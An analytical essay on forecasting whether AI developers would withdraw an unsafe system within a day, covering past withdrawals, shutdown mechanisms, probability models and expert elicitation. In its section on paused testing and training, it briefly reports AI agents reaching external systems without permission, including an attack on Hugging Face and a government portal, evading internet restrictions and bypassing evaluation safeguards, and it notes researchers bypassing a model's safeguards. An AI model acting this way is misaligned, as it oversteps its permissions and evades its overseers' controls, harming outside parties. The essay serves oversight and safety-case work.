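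A chief executive who says "we will withdraw it, no question" is stating a resolution. It may be sincere and exactly what the company's staff need to hear. But the people who rely on the safety case have no control over whether she keeps it, so they need a detached estimate of the probability that she will. An evaluator should not record her answer as a forecast of 100%, or average it with an outside estimate of 70%. It is more useful to ask her for facts that an outsider would not know, such as who in the company would object to a withdrawal, what the company has promised its largest customers, and whether the board has ever discussed what it would do if a competitor with the same problem stayed online.

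Experiments also give reason to distrust people's forecasts of their own conduct. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, or 27.4 if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Buehler and his colleagues also found this optimism for other tasks, at university and outside it. When they asked people to think aloud while predicting, most talked about their plans and few about how long similar tasks had taken them before. People who connected their past experience to the prediction lost the bias. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish relied more on the past, but they expected the task to take longer than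 it did.

The students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. If a developer expected a withdrawal to take 16 hours and was wrong by the same proportion, it would need about 26 hours and miss the one-day deadline. Writing a thesis is very different from switching off servers, so an evaluator shouldn't use 1.6 as a correction factor. The students also presumably wanted to finish, whereas a developer may not want to withdraw its system, so the experiments are better evidence of how quickly a willing developer could act than of whether it would be willing. They do suggest asking for previous cases before asking for a plan. Barrett and colleagues include the planning fallacy in their checklist of possible defeaters, but they apply it to the time needed to finish the safety case. An evaluator should also apply it to the one-day deadline, by checking how long real withdrawals have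 taken.

### Assigning people to argue the other side

A developer has a further reason to be optimistic, because it wants the safety case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, which psychologists divide into accuracy-oriented reasoning, where people want the right answer, and goal-oriented reasoning, where they want to reach a particular answer. A developer may set out to show that its system is safe when it should be finding out whether it is. For the withdrawal claim, it might describe the successful drill in detail but not mention the sales director who has asked for a veto over shutdowns.

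To counter the developer's bias, Barrett and colleagues propose letting it argue as strongly as it can and appointing opponents to find flaws. They compare this with a trial, in which nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because the prosecutor is biased the other way. The team first attacks its own case, partly by holding a "pre-mortem", in which it imagines that the case has failed and looks for the most likely reason. Experts elsewhere in the company then look for further defeaters, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The team revises the case after each stage. As evidence that outside review works, they cite a review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

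The comparison with a trial leaves out the judge, who weighs the arguments from both sides. Two biased parties do not produce an accurate probability by arguing, and there is no reason to expect their biases to be equally strong. If the developer says 0.95 and its opponent says 0.20, there is no particular reason to think the average, about 0.58, is accurate. The opponents are more useful for finding reasons, which someone else then has to weigh. A prosecutor can also demand documents, while an outside reviewer usually sees only what the developer chooses to show. To attack the withdrawal claim properly, the opponents would need to see customer contracts, revenue figures and the rules on who can overrule the safety committee. A good pre-mortem for this claim would start by assuming that 24 hours have passed since the finding and the system is still running.

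### Making withdrawal more likely

Vavova thinks people should take their poor records into account. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can avoid trying at a stressful time and arrange support. A developer can likewise treat a low probability of withdrawal as a reason to change its arrangements, which is one way this forecast differs from a weather forecast.

One option is a shutdown authority independent of management, a person or committee that can order a withdrawal without the executives' consent. It needs its own access to the controls and protection against dismissal, because otherwise it can only advise. Suppose that management would act in time with probability 0.70 and the authority with probability 0.85. If these were independent, the chance that at least one of them acts would be 1 − 0.30 × 0.15, or about 0.96. They probably aren't independent, because a disputed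 finding that makes management stall could make the authority hesitate too. If the authority acts in only half the cases where management doesn't, the chance falls to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85. This is still a large improvement over 0.70, but the evaluator has to estimate how likely the authority is to act after management has refused, which is harder than estimating how likely it is to act in general.

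The developer can also agree in advance on triggers, the events that require it to withdraw the system. The argument about what counts as unacceptable then takes place before anyone is losing money. Nobody can list novel attacks beforehand, so a trigger for them would have to be a step in a procedure, such as a signed finding or a missed monitoring report. A developer can also cheat by setting its triggers so high that they almost never occur, which lets it honestly claim that it would act on every one.

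An automatic cut-off shuts the system down unless someone acts to keep it running. For example, the system could stop answering requests unless an outside reviewer renews its permission every day. If managers could not agree on what to do, the system would shut down, whereas under an ordinary protocol it would keep running. The evaluator still has to predict whether managers would disable the cut-off, but disabling it takes a deliberate act that leaves a record. If the mechanism works with probability 0.98 and managers leave it alone with probability 0.90, the probability of a timely withdrawal is about 0.88. Drills also become more valuable, because more of the claim depends on equipment that engineers can test.

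The drawback is false alarms. If the service goes down for thousands of customers because the reviewer is ill, managers will have a good reason to weaken the cut-off, and the probability of 0.90 will be too high the next time. Forecasters should therefore state which arrangements they assume and who can change them.

### How much a published commitment is worth

Publishing a promise to withdraw is easier than making any of these arrangements, so it is weaker evidence. Suppose 90% of developers that would withdraw publish such a promise, and so do 60% of those that would not. An evaluator who starts with a probability of 0.60 that the developer would withdraw should then raise it to 0.54/0.78, or about 0.69. The promise may also make withdrawal more likely, because breaking it in public would be embarrassing, but only if it is still in force when the emergency comes.

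A company can remove a commitment before the situation it was written for arises, as happened with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the AI company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. The policy used to contain a pledge to pause, which the company dropped when it revised the policy in February 2026. An evaluator who had relied on the pledge for a forecast about 2027 would have had to start again. The revision is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a signed finding, because revising a policy is different from breaking it, and a pledge to pause is different from a promise to withdraw a system that customers already use. Nor can anyone estimate from a single revision how often companies drop their commitments.

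The evaluator can include this possibility in the forecast. Suppose the developer would withdraw in time with probability 0.90 if its promise were still in force and 0.40 if it had dropped the promise. Suppose also that the promise has an 80% chance of still being in force when the emergency happens. The overall probability of withdrawing in time is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80. The 80% may be too high, however, because the commercial pressure that makes withdrawal expensive also gives the developer a reason to rewrite the promise. If the chance under such pressure is only 50%, the overall probability falls to 0.65.

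The rules for changing a policy therefore deserve as much attention as its promises. A commitment that managers can delete overnight adds little to their stated intentions. If they must give six months' notice or obtain the outside reviewer's consent, they cannot easily drop it during an emergency. The safety case could also include a condition that it lapses as soon as the developer weakens the policy. The developer would then need a new argument for keeping the system in use, and the evaluator would have a reason to make a new forecast.

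## How fast systems have been withdrawn in the past

An evaluator can get a starting probability for the withdrawal claim by looking at what AI companies did when their own systems went wrong. These cases form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one being forecast that their frequencies can inform the estimate. If companies had acted within a day in 8 out of 10 cases, the evaluator would start near 0.8 and then adjust for anything unusual about this developer.

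Choosing the reference class is harder than counting the cases in it. The emergency withdrawal of a chatbot is also a product recall and a response to a security incident, and companies may handle these at very different speeds. Probability theory has no rule for choosing the right class. Narrowing the class leaves only a few cases that closely resemble the withdrawal being forecast, and broadening it adds cases that may have little to do with that withdrawal.

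### Withdrawals from public use

The class used here consists of publicly available AI systems whose developer later removed or restricted the system, a version of it or one feature because of a safety or behaviour problem. The response has three stages. Detection lasts from the start of the problem until the developer recognises it, decision until someone orders a response, and execution until the response is complete. The withdrawal claim covers only decision and execution, because its time is counted from when the developer receives a finding.

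| System | Detection | Decision | Execution | Within a day of detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Within hours of launch | Same day | Offline about 16 hours after launch | Yes |
| Meta's Galactica demo, November 2022 | Public criticism from the first day, 15 November | By 17 November | Demo offline on 17 November | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | By 27 April, three days after the rollout began | By 28 April | About 24 hours | No |
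| xAI's Grok, replies on X, July 2025 | Less than 16 hours | Same day | Faulty update active for about 16 hours | Yes |
| xAI's Grok, image editing, January 2026 | Complaints from about 1 January | First limits on 9 January | Wider limits from 14 January | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Government acted three days after launch | Government order on 12 June | Same day | Yes, under orders |

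Tay was a chatbot on Twitter that users taught to post racist messages, and Galactica was a language model for scientific writing that produced convincing falsehoods. Neither had paying customers, so withdrawing them did their makers little harm beyond embarrassment. Meta took only Galactica's demo offline and left the weights available to researchers. The "no" for Galactica depends on counting from the first criticism. If Meta's managers recognised the problem only on the second day, the answer could be "yes".

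The GPT-4o case has the best public record. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. OpenAI wanted to undo the update and had an earlier version ready, but still needed about two days after recognising the problem. Most of that time went to carrying out the rollback, which OpenAI deliberately slowed to keep the service stable. The response time would be longer if counted from the first warning,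 since some expert testers had told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, posted praise of Hitler after a faulty update, and xAI suspended its text replies the same day. In January 2026, after users had used Grok to undress people in photographs, xAI first limited image generation to paying customers and only later blocked such edits more widely. The table omits a May 2025 incident because xAI corrected an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions without withdrawing anything.

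### Who withdrew Claude Fable 5

The Fable 5 suspension looks like the best match for the withdrawal claim, since it concerned cyber misuse of a frontier system, but Anthropic did not make the decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after launch. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

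The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) quotes a company notice that dates the suspension to 12 June. If that date is in Eastern time, Anthropic decided on the suspension and carried it out in less than seven hours. Access returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

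This is good evidence that a large developer can shut off a popular model within hours on a Friday evening. It is weak evidence about whether a developer would choose to, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order and said publicly that a narrow bypass should not justify a recall. Anthropic also found in its own tests that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If the Amazon report had gone only to Anthropic, the company would probably have left the model online and improved the safeguards, and that might have been the right decision. The episode provides little evidence of what Anthropic would have done if it had agreed with the finding, which is the harder question for the withdrawal claim.

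Two other decisions from 2026 fall outside the class. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic reversed a feature a day after launch, following complaints from researchers and developers. That was fast, but it gave customers what they wanted. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* covered OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision may have been expensive, but no customer lost a system they were already using.

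### From the table to a probability

Excluding Fable 5, the table has five cases in which the developer made the decision. In two of them, Tay and Grok's replies, the developer acted within a day. The simplest estimate of the probability that a developer acts that quickly is 2/5, or 0.40, but five cases leave a lot of uncertainty, which a Beta distribution can express.

Let *p* be the long-run proportion of such cases in which developers act within a day. Suppose that before looking at any cases, the evaluator considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After *s* cases within a day out of *n*, Bayes' rule makes the plausibility of each value proportional to

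$$p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s},$$

which is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s* + 1. With *s* = 2 and *n* = 5 the parameters are 3 and 4, and the density is 60*p*²(1 − *p*)³. Its mean is the probability that the next case will be within a day:

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

For a 95% interval, the evaluator finds the values of *p* that cut off 2.5% of the distribution at each end. The share of the distribution below a value *x* is

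$$F(x) = 20x^3(1-x)^3 + 15x^4(1-x)^2 + 6x^5(1-x) + x^6.$$

At *x* = 0.118, the first three terms are about 0.0225, 0.0023 and 0.0001, and the last is negligible, so they total about 0.025. At *x* = 0.777, they total about 0.975. The interval therefore runs from about 0.12 to 0.78.

Barrett and colleagues assumed a probability of 0.8 for the withdrawal claim, which is just above this interval. This is only a weak objection to their figure, because one more timely case would extend the interval past 0.8. If anything, the interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the five cases are independent, though two come from the same company, and that a future withdrawal will resemble them.

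### How the answer moves

Different ways of counting the same few events give noticeably different results:

| What the evaluator counts | Timely cases | Starting probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer removed the fault within a day | 2 of 5 | 0.43 | 0.12–0.78 |
| The same, including Fable 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.18–0.82 |
| The whole system went offline within a day | 1 of 5 | 0.29 | 0.04–0.64 |
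| The developer took any step to reduce harm within a day | 3 of 5 | 0.57 | 0.22–0.88 |
| The developer removed the fault within three days | 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.36–0.96 |

The third row is closest to the strict wording of the withdrawal claim, which treats any partial restriction as a failure, and only Tay passes in that row. The fourth row gives OpenAI credit for changing GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night. The last row allows three days instead of one, which turns Galactica and GPT-4o into successes, so the deadline matters as much as the choice of cases. An evaluator who has seen this table could pick whichever row supports the safety case, so the counting rule should be written down before anyone looks up the outcomes.

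All five rows are also biased because the class contains only systems whose developers eventually acted. The 0.43 is therefore an estimate of how often developers act within a day *if they act at all*. Nobody knows what share of serious findings developers respond to, but if it were 70%, the probability of a timely response to a finding would be 0.70 × 0.43, or about 0.30.

Unfinished cases create a similar problem. Suppose two other systems are still online a week after their developers recognised a serious fault. Leaving them out until they are resolved would bias the count towards fast responses, because slow cases are more likely to be unfinished on the day of the count. The evaluator can already record both as having missed a one-day deadline. Adding them gives 2 timely cases out of 7, a starting probability of 0.33 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.65. A case that is only ten hours old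 could still meet the deadline, so the evaluator should leave it out for now.

Failures that never become public could push the estimate in either direction. A company may never disclose a fault that it fixes within a day, or one that it finds and leaves alone. If there were five such hidden cases and all five companies acted within a day, the count would become 7 out of 10 and the starting probability 0.67. If none did, the count would become 2 out of 10 and the probability 0.25. The Beta interval does not include this uncertainty, because it covers only the chance variation in a small sample.

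Publicity may also have sped up the known withdrawals. Anyone could see what Tay and Grok posted, and journalists wrote about it within hours. A signed finding that a system gives too much help to hackers might stay inside the company for days, with nobody outside pressing for a response. An evaluator could reduce this bias by asking the developer for its internal incident log, including incidents that led to no withdrawal.

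### Pauses in testing and training

In several incidents in 2026, companies paused evaluations and training runs after AI agents they were testing or training reached external systems without permission. These cases belong in a separate group because pausing research doesn't cut off customers. They are still useful because the records often include alerts that the public would never have seen.

The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it, not the developer whose agents were responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the platform ended the attack two days after detecting it. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it connected its own agents with the attack on 20 July, a day after a security alert. How quickly OpenAI responded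 depends on where the clock starts and stops:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: first alert about the evaluation | 19 July: staff begin stopping active runs | 22 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: new alert | 19 July, 17:37 UTC: staff begin stopping active runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 19 July: new alert | 25 July: all training and inference of the main model stopped | 6 days |
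| 19 July: new alert | 29 July: one more version from the same model family shut down | 10 days |

Only the second row would count as timely. In the first row, staff investigated the June alert and advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary, so the delay came from a judgment that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The last row shows how hard it can be to find every copy, since OpenAI (2026) had announced only the day before that it had deactivated the model.

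A fast response can also end too soon. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI took a compromised software service offline within the day. It rebuilt the service and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. This is a good reason for the withdrawal question to require that the system stay offline until an outside reviewer agrees it is safe.

OpenAI has since set itself a much shorter deadline. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run. On 19 July, this rule would have required a pause at about 12:33, five hours before OpenAI began one. It might not have helped on 27 June, because it applies when staff are undecided,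 and staff that day had decided the run could continue. OpenAI also says it paused some frontier-model inference in its research clusters immediately after the incident. An evaluator can check later alerts against the rule, but should not count it as a case until those records exist.

Detection took far longer in an incident in Australia. An OpenAI agent entered a government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of this in August, so even an immediate response would have come about two months after the entry. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that Australian officials criticised the company for telling them almost three months after the event. Slow detection counts against the separate claim that findings come promptly, not against the withdrawal claim.

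Later responses have been broader. After another agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that training run and, by 25 September, had announced a pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, which would mean the response took days. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer, in which case it possibly took months. In October, The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported that Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The company had found the incidents while reviewing past runs, so most of the delay was probably again in detection.

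This group has too few usable times for a percentage to mean much. The incidents suggest that a company can begin a pause within hours once it takes an alert seriously, but that it may take weeks to start taking the alert seriously.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a longer record of withdrawing dangerous systems, and its regulators can order withdrawals. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in November with an emergency directive on what pilots should do if the aircraft's automatic controls pushed the nose down. In December, the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the planes kept flying. On 10 March 2019, a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators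 on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash and 135 days after its first. It spent most of those 135 days deciding whether one crash was enough evidence, and in the meantime it issued new instructions for pilots that let the planes stay in service. Once the FAA ordered the grounding, it happened quickly, as with Fable 5. AI developers also have options short of withdrawal, such as adding a filter or changing the model's instructions. An evaluator should therefore expect a developer to try these first when a finding leaves any room for doubt.

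The actual withdrawal times carry over less well. Accident investigators had wreckage and flight recorders, and several national regulators could each ground the aircraft in their airspace. When China and Europe did so, the FAA came under pressure to follow. A developer deciding alone whether to withdraw a system over a disputed cyber risk might face no such pressure.

### Curves for operators who have not yet acted

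Nuclear engineers analyze deadlines in more detail as part of human reliability analysis, the study of how often people fail at tasks that safety depends on. When something goes wrong at a reactor, the control-room crew has a limited time to diagnose the problem and respond before damage begins. Analysts estimate the probability that the crew has not yet responded at each time *t*, then read off the value at the deadline.

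A handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 contains a well-known curve of this kind. For a single abnormal event, it puts the probability that the crew has failed to diagnose the problem at 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20, 0.001 after 30 and 0.0001 after an hour. These figures relied heavily on expert judgment. Later researchers timed crews in simulators and fitted curves to the results, often of this form:

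$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *T* is the time the crew takes, *m* is the median time, σ measures how much these times vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a developer's median time to withdraw a system were 12 hours and σ were 1, the probability of it taking more than 24 hours would be 1 − Φ(ln 2), or about 0.24.

Applied here, the method gives a probability for every deadline at once, so an evaluator can see what would change if the safety case allowed two days instead of one. It also uses every recorded time, whereas counting successes treats a withdrawal after 25 hours the same as one after a month. It can include unfinished cases too, because if a system is still online after a week, we know that *T* is longer than a week.

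The steep fall in the nuclear curve does not carry over. A reactor crew wants to prevent the accident and fails because it is confused or short of time, so extra time helps enormously. A developer may understand the finding perfectly and decide not to withdraw, for the commercial reasons already described. If *q* is the probability that it never acts, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{not acted by } t) = q + (1-q)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

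The table uses the same invented median of 12 hours and σ of 1, and compares a developer that will certainly act with one for which *q* is 0.2.

| Time since the finding | Not yet acted, *q* = 0 | Not yet acted, *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 2 days | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 7 days | 0.004 | 0.20 |

For the willing developer, extending the deadline from one day to seven almost removes the risk of missing it. For the other developer, the risk never falls below 0.2 however long the deadline is. Drills can provide estimates of *m* and σ, much as simulators do for reactor crews, but not of *q*. The public record helps little with *q* because it contains so few systems that a developer knew to be unsafe and kept running. An evaluator who needs a value for *q* will have to ask people for their judgment.

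## How to ask experts for the probability

Small features of a question change the probabilities experts give. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked about 180 people on his training courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. The first number worked as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. For the withdrawal claim, emailing a few experts to ask how likely withdrawal within 24 hours is, then averaging their replies, is quick but does not guard against such effects.

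A question that mentions 24 hours could have the same effect. It is safer to ask how long withdrawal will take and calculate the probability afterwards. The clock starts at the signed finding and stops when the last copy goes offline, as in the rewritten question. Since some developers will never withdraw, the evaluator needs two questions:

1. What is the probability that the developer withdraws the system within 30 days of the finding?
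2. If it does, how many hours will it take?

### Choosing and preparing the panel

O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts, because a larger group takes longer to discuss the question without adding much knowledge. The panel could include someone who runs large online services, an incident responder, a specialist in corporate governance who has seen boards weigh safety against revenue, and two outsiders with no stake in the result. The developer's managers want the safety case to succeed, so they can submit facts in writing instead of joining the panel. O'Hagan suggests the same for eminent people whose opinions are too fixed for a discussion. He also advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another member, so an engineer and her boss should not both be on the panel.

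One of the outsiders should have a good record in forecasting, even if they know little about AI companies. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete three laboratory tasks in a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. Of the novices with access to language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% and 8%, and the median virologist 40% and 30%. The groups surveyed were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the results support consulting others alongside virologists, but not leaving virologists out.

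Before the meeting, the evaluator sends everyone a dossier of evidence. Without one, experts rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, often a famous case or one they worked on. The dossier for this question should contain past withdrawals, counted under several rules, the developer's drill records and incident log, its contracts with large customers, and the rules on who can overrule the safety committee. The experts can add evidence of their own. They then practise on a question whose answer the facilitator knows, such as how long a past cloud outage lasted, so that the facilitator can see who has misunderstood quartiles and correct them early.

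### From quartiles to a curve

Each expert first works alone, writing down the shortest and longest times she would find believable. She then imagines hearing that the withdrawal took slightly longer than her upper limit. If she would believe the report, her range is too narrow. Starting with the extremes makes her less likely to settle on one figure and stay too close to it.

O'Hagan attaches no exact probability to this range, because people are bad at telling degrees of near-certainty apart. In another of his classroom exercises, people estimated how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. He first asked some for a time they were 95% sure of not exceeding, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. In some studies, as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value.

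The expert therefore describes her uncertainty with less extreme judgments. She thinks the withdrawal is equally likely to take less or more time than her median. She also thinks there is a 25% chance that it takes less time than her lower quartile, and a 25% chance that it takes more than her upper quartile. The answers below, from three members of the panel, are invented and assume that the developer withdraws within 30 days.

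| Expert | Probability of withdrawal within 30 days | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Within 24 hours, if it withdraws | Within 24 hours, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations engineer | 0.97 | 3 h | 5 h | 8 h | 0.984 | 0.95 |
| Incident responder | 0.90 | 3.5 h | 7 h | 14 h | 0.885 | 0.80 |
| Governance specialist | 0.67 | 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | 0.750 | 0.50 |

The governance specialist's answer needs no curve, because her upper quartile is exactly 24 hours. For the other two, the evaluator fits the bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale that nuclear engineers use for response times. If *w* is the probability of withdrawal within 30 days, *m* the median, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ the quartiles, then

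$$P(T \le 24) = w \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(24/m)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(Q_3/Q_1)}{1.35}.$$

For the incident responder, σ is ln(14/3.5)/1.35, or about 1.03, so ln(24/7)/σ is about 1.20. The standard normal distribution has 0.885 of its area below 1.20, and multiplying that area by 0.90 gives 0.80.

Other curves would pass through the same quartiles. A log-logistic curve, which has a thicker tail, gives the incident responder a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.80 at 24 hours, so the choice of curve hardly matters there, but it matters more at longer times. If the developer does withdraw, the chance that it takes more than seven days is about 0.1% under the first curve and about 0.65% under the log-logistic curve. Neither figure is strong evidence of what the expert believes, since she was never asked about anything so unlikely.

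### Discussion, revision and the written record

The facilitator now shows everyone the answers and asks for reasons. The panel should first discuss whether the developer will act at all, because that accounts for more of the disagreement than the timing does. If the governance specialist accepted the engineer's 0.97 for withdrawal within 30 days but kept her own times, her overall probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.73. If she accepted the engineer's times but kept her own 0.67, it would rise only to 0.66.

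Suppose the specialist has noticed a clause that lets the chief executive suspend the emergency protocol for legal review, and the engineer has not read it. Their disagreement then comes from something the panel can look up, which is much better than a difference in temperament. The facilitator draws out the quieter members and stops people from repeating points, since an argument is no stronger when two people make it. Afterwards the experts revise their answers.

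Discussion can also produce agreement without adding any knowledge. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes the individual estimates behind its results, so readers can see this happen. At a two-hour online workshop run by the nonprofit SaferAI, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group with a language model's help would succeed in creating malware. They were to assume that a given hacking exercise was the hardest the model could solve, and they knew that the estimate without a model was 25%. They worked in two separate groups.

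For the fourth of the five exercises, the first group's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. The second group's two estimates went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. Estimates converged within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, but an evaluator who had convened only one group would have seen experts nearly agree and probably trusted the result.

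The facilitator should keep the first estimates as well as the final ones, along with the reasons for any change. In O'Hagan's case study, a forecast of long-term illness among older people in Britain, five experts agreed on a probability of 0.2 that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4%, although only one had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts defended it, but nobody recorded their argument. He concedes that a reader of the record will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible. For the withdrawal claim, the record should also list each expert's interests and training. It can attach reasons to anonymous labels so that people speak freely.

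### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The process so far doesn't specify whether the experts meet or who produces the final number. Three well-known protocols differ on both points because each guards against a different error.

In a Delphi study, a facilitator collects the experts' estimates, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and asks them to answer again, for two or more rounds. The experts do not usually meet. Anonymity stops junior experts from deferring to senior ones and keeps a forceful expert from dominating. On the withdrawal question, the engineer would learn that an unnamed colleague had answered 0.50 because of a suspension clause, but could not easily question that colleague about it.

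Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, tallied the results of experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Its final answers were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. This is a good record, but many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, who had less to teach one another than a panel of specialists would. Working at a distance also makes misunderstandings harder to spot. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version of Delphi that asks for probability distributions, it emailed detailed instructions to the experts. According to O'Hagan, their answers showed that they had not read the instructions or had not fully understood them.

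IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", has exactly two rounds of private answers with a discussion in between. In the discussion, the experts compare their answers and reasons, clear up ambiguous wording, and share evidence. They don't have to agree, which removes much of the pressure to conform. After the second round, the facilitator combines the results. For the withdrawal question, the engineer could ask about the suspension clause, read it, and still submit 0.95.

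*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol by randomly dividing 76 people into eight groups and asking them to predict 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individuals' estimates. Estimates also improved after the discussion round, though some of that improvement may have come from thinking about the same question twice.

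The SaferAI workshop also used IDEA, but the discussion did not clear up the wording. Experts had 15 minutes for each exercise, including five for discussion. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two after learning that they had misread the wording. Others made different assumptions about how long the criminals had, or about whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. A clairvoyance test before the workshop would probably have caught most of these problems.

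SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, starts in much the same way but ends with a single group judgment. The experts meet, compare their private answers, and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The group judgment can reflect the quality of the arguments, which a formula for combining answers ignores. An average gives the engineer's 0.95 full weight even if everyone, including the engineer, now thinks she overlooked the suspension clause. The group might decide that an observer would side mostly with the governance specialist, and settle on 0.65, though none of them has to hold that view personally. O'Hagan, who helped to develop SHELF, reports that in his experience experts have always managed to agree on the observer's view.

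Agreement of this kind risks groupthink, in which a group can become too confident because it is trying to agree. The facilitator checks whether the group's curve is narrower than the private ones without any argument in the discussion to justify it. At the group stage, O'Hagan also recommends switching from quartiles to direct probabilities, such as the probability that withdrawal takes more than 6, 10 or 20 hours. By then the experts have heard so many figures that a new one is unlikely to anchor them, and the switch discourages them from haggling over a compromise between their medians.

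In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) gave three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions with known answers. The specialists answered alone online and later as a group. The paper compares the group's score with the score of an equal-weight average of the private answers and with the best individual's score.

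| Measure | SHELF group | Equal-weight average | Best individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 18.8 | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 34.9 | 37.3 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

SHELF did better than the plain average on all three measures, though a method that weights experts by past accuracy had the smallest squared error. This is weak evidence because the comparison used only three experts and ten questions. The group also had an advantage because it had seen the questions before. Its curves tended to be narrower than the averaged ones, which could equally be due to overconfidence or knowledge.

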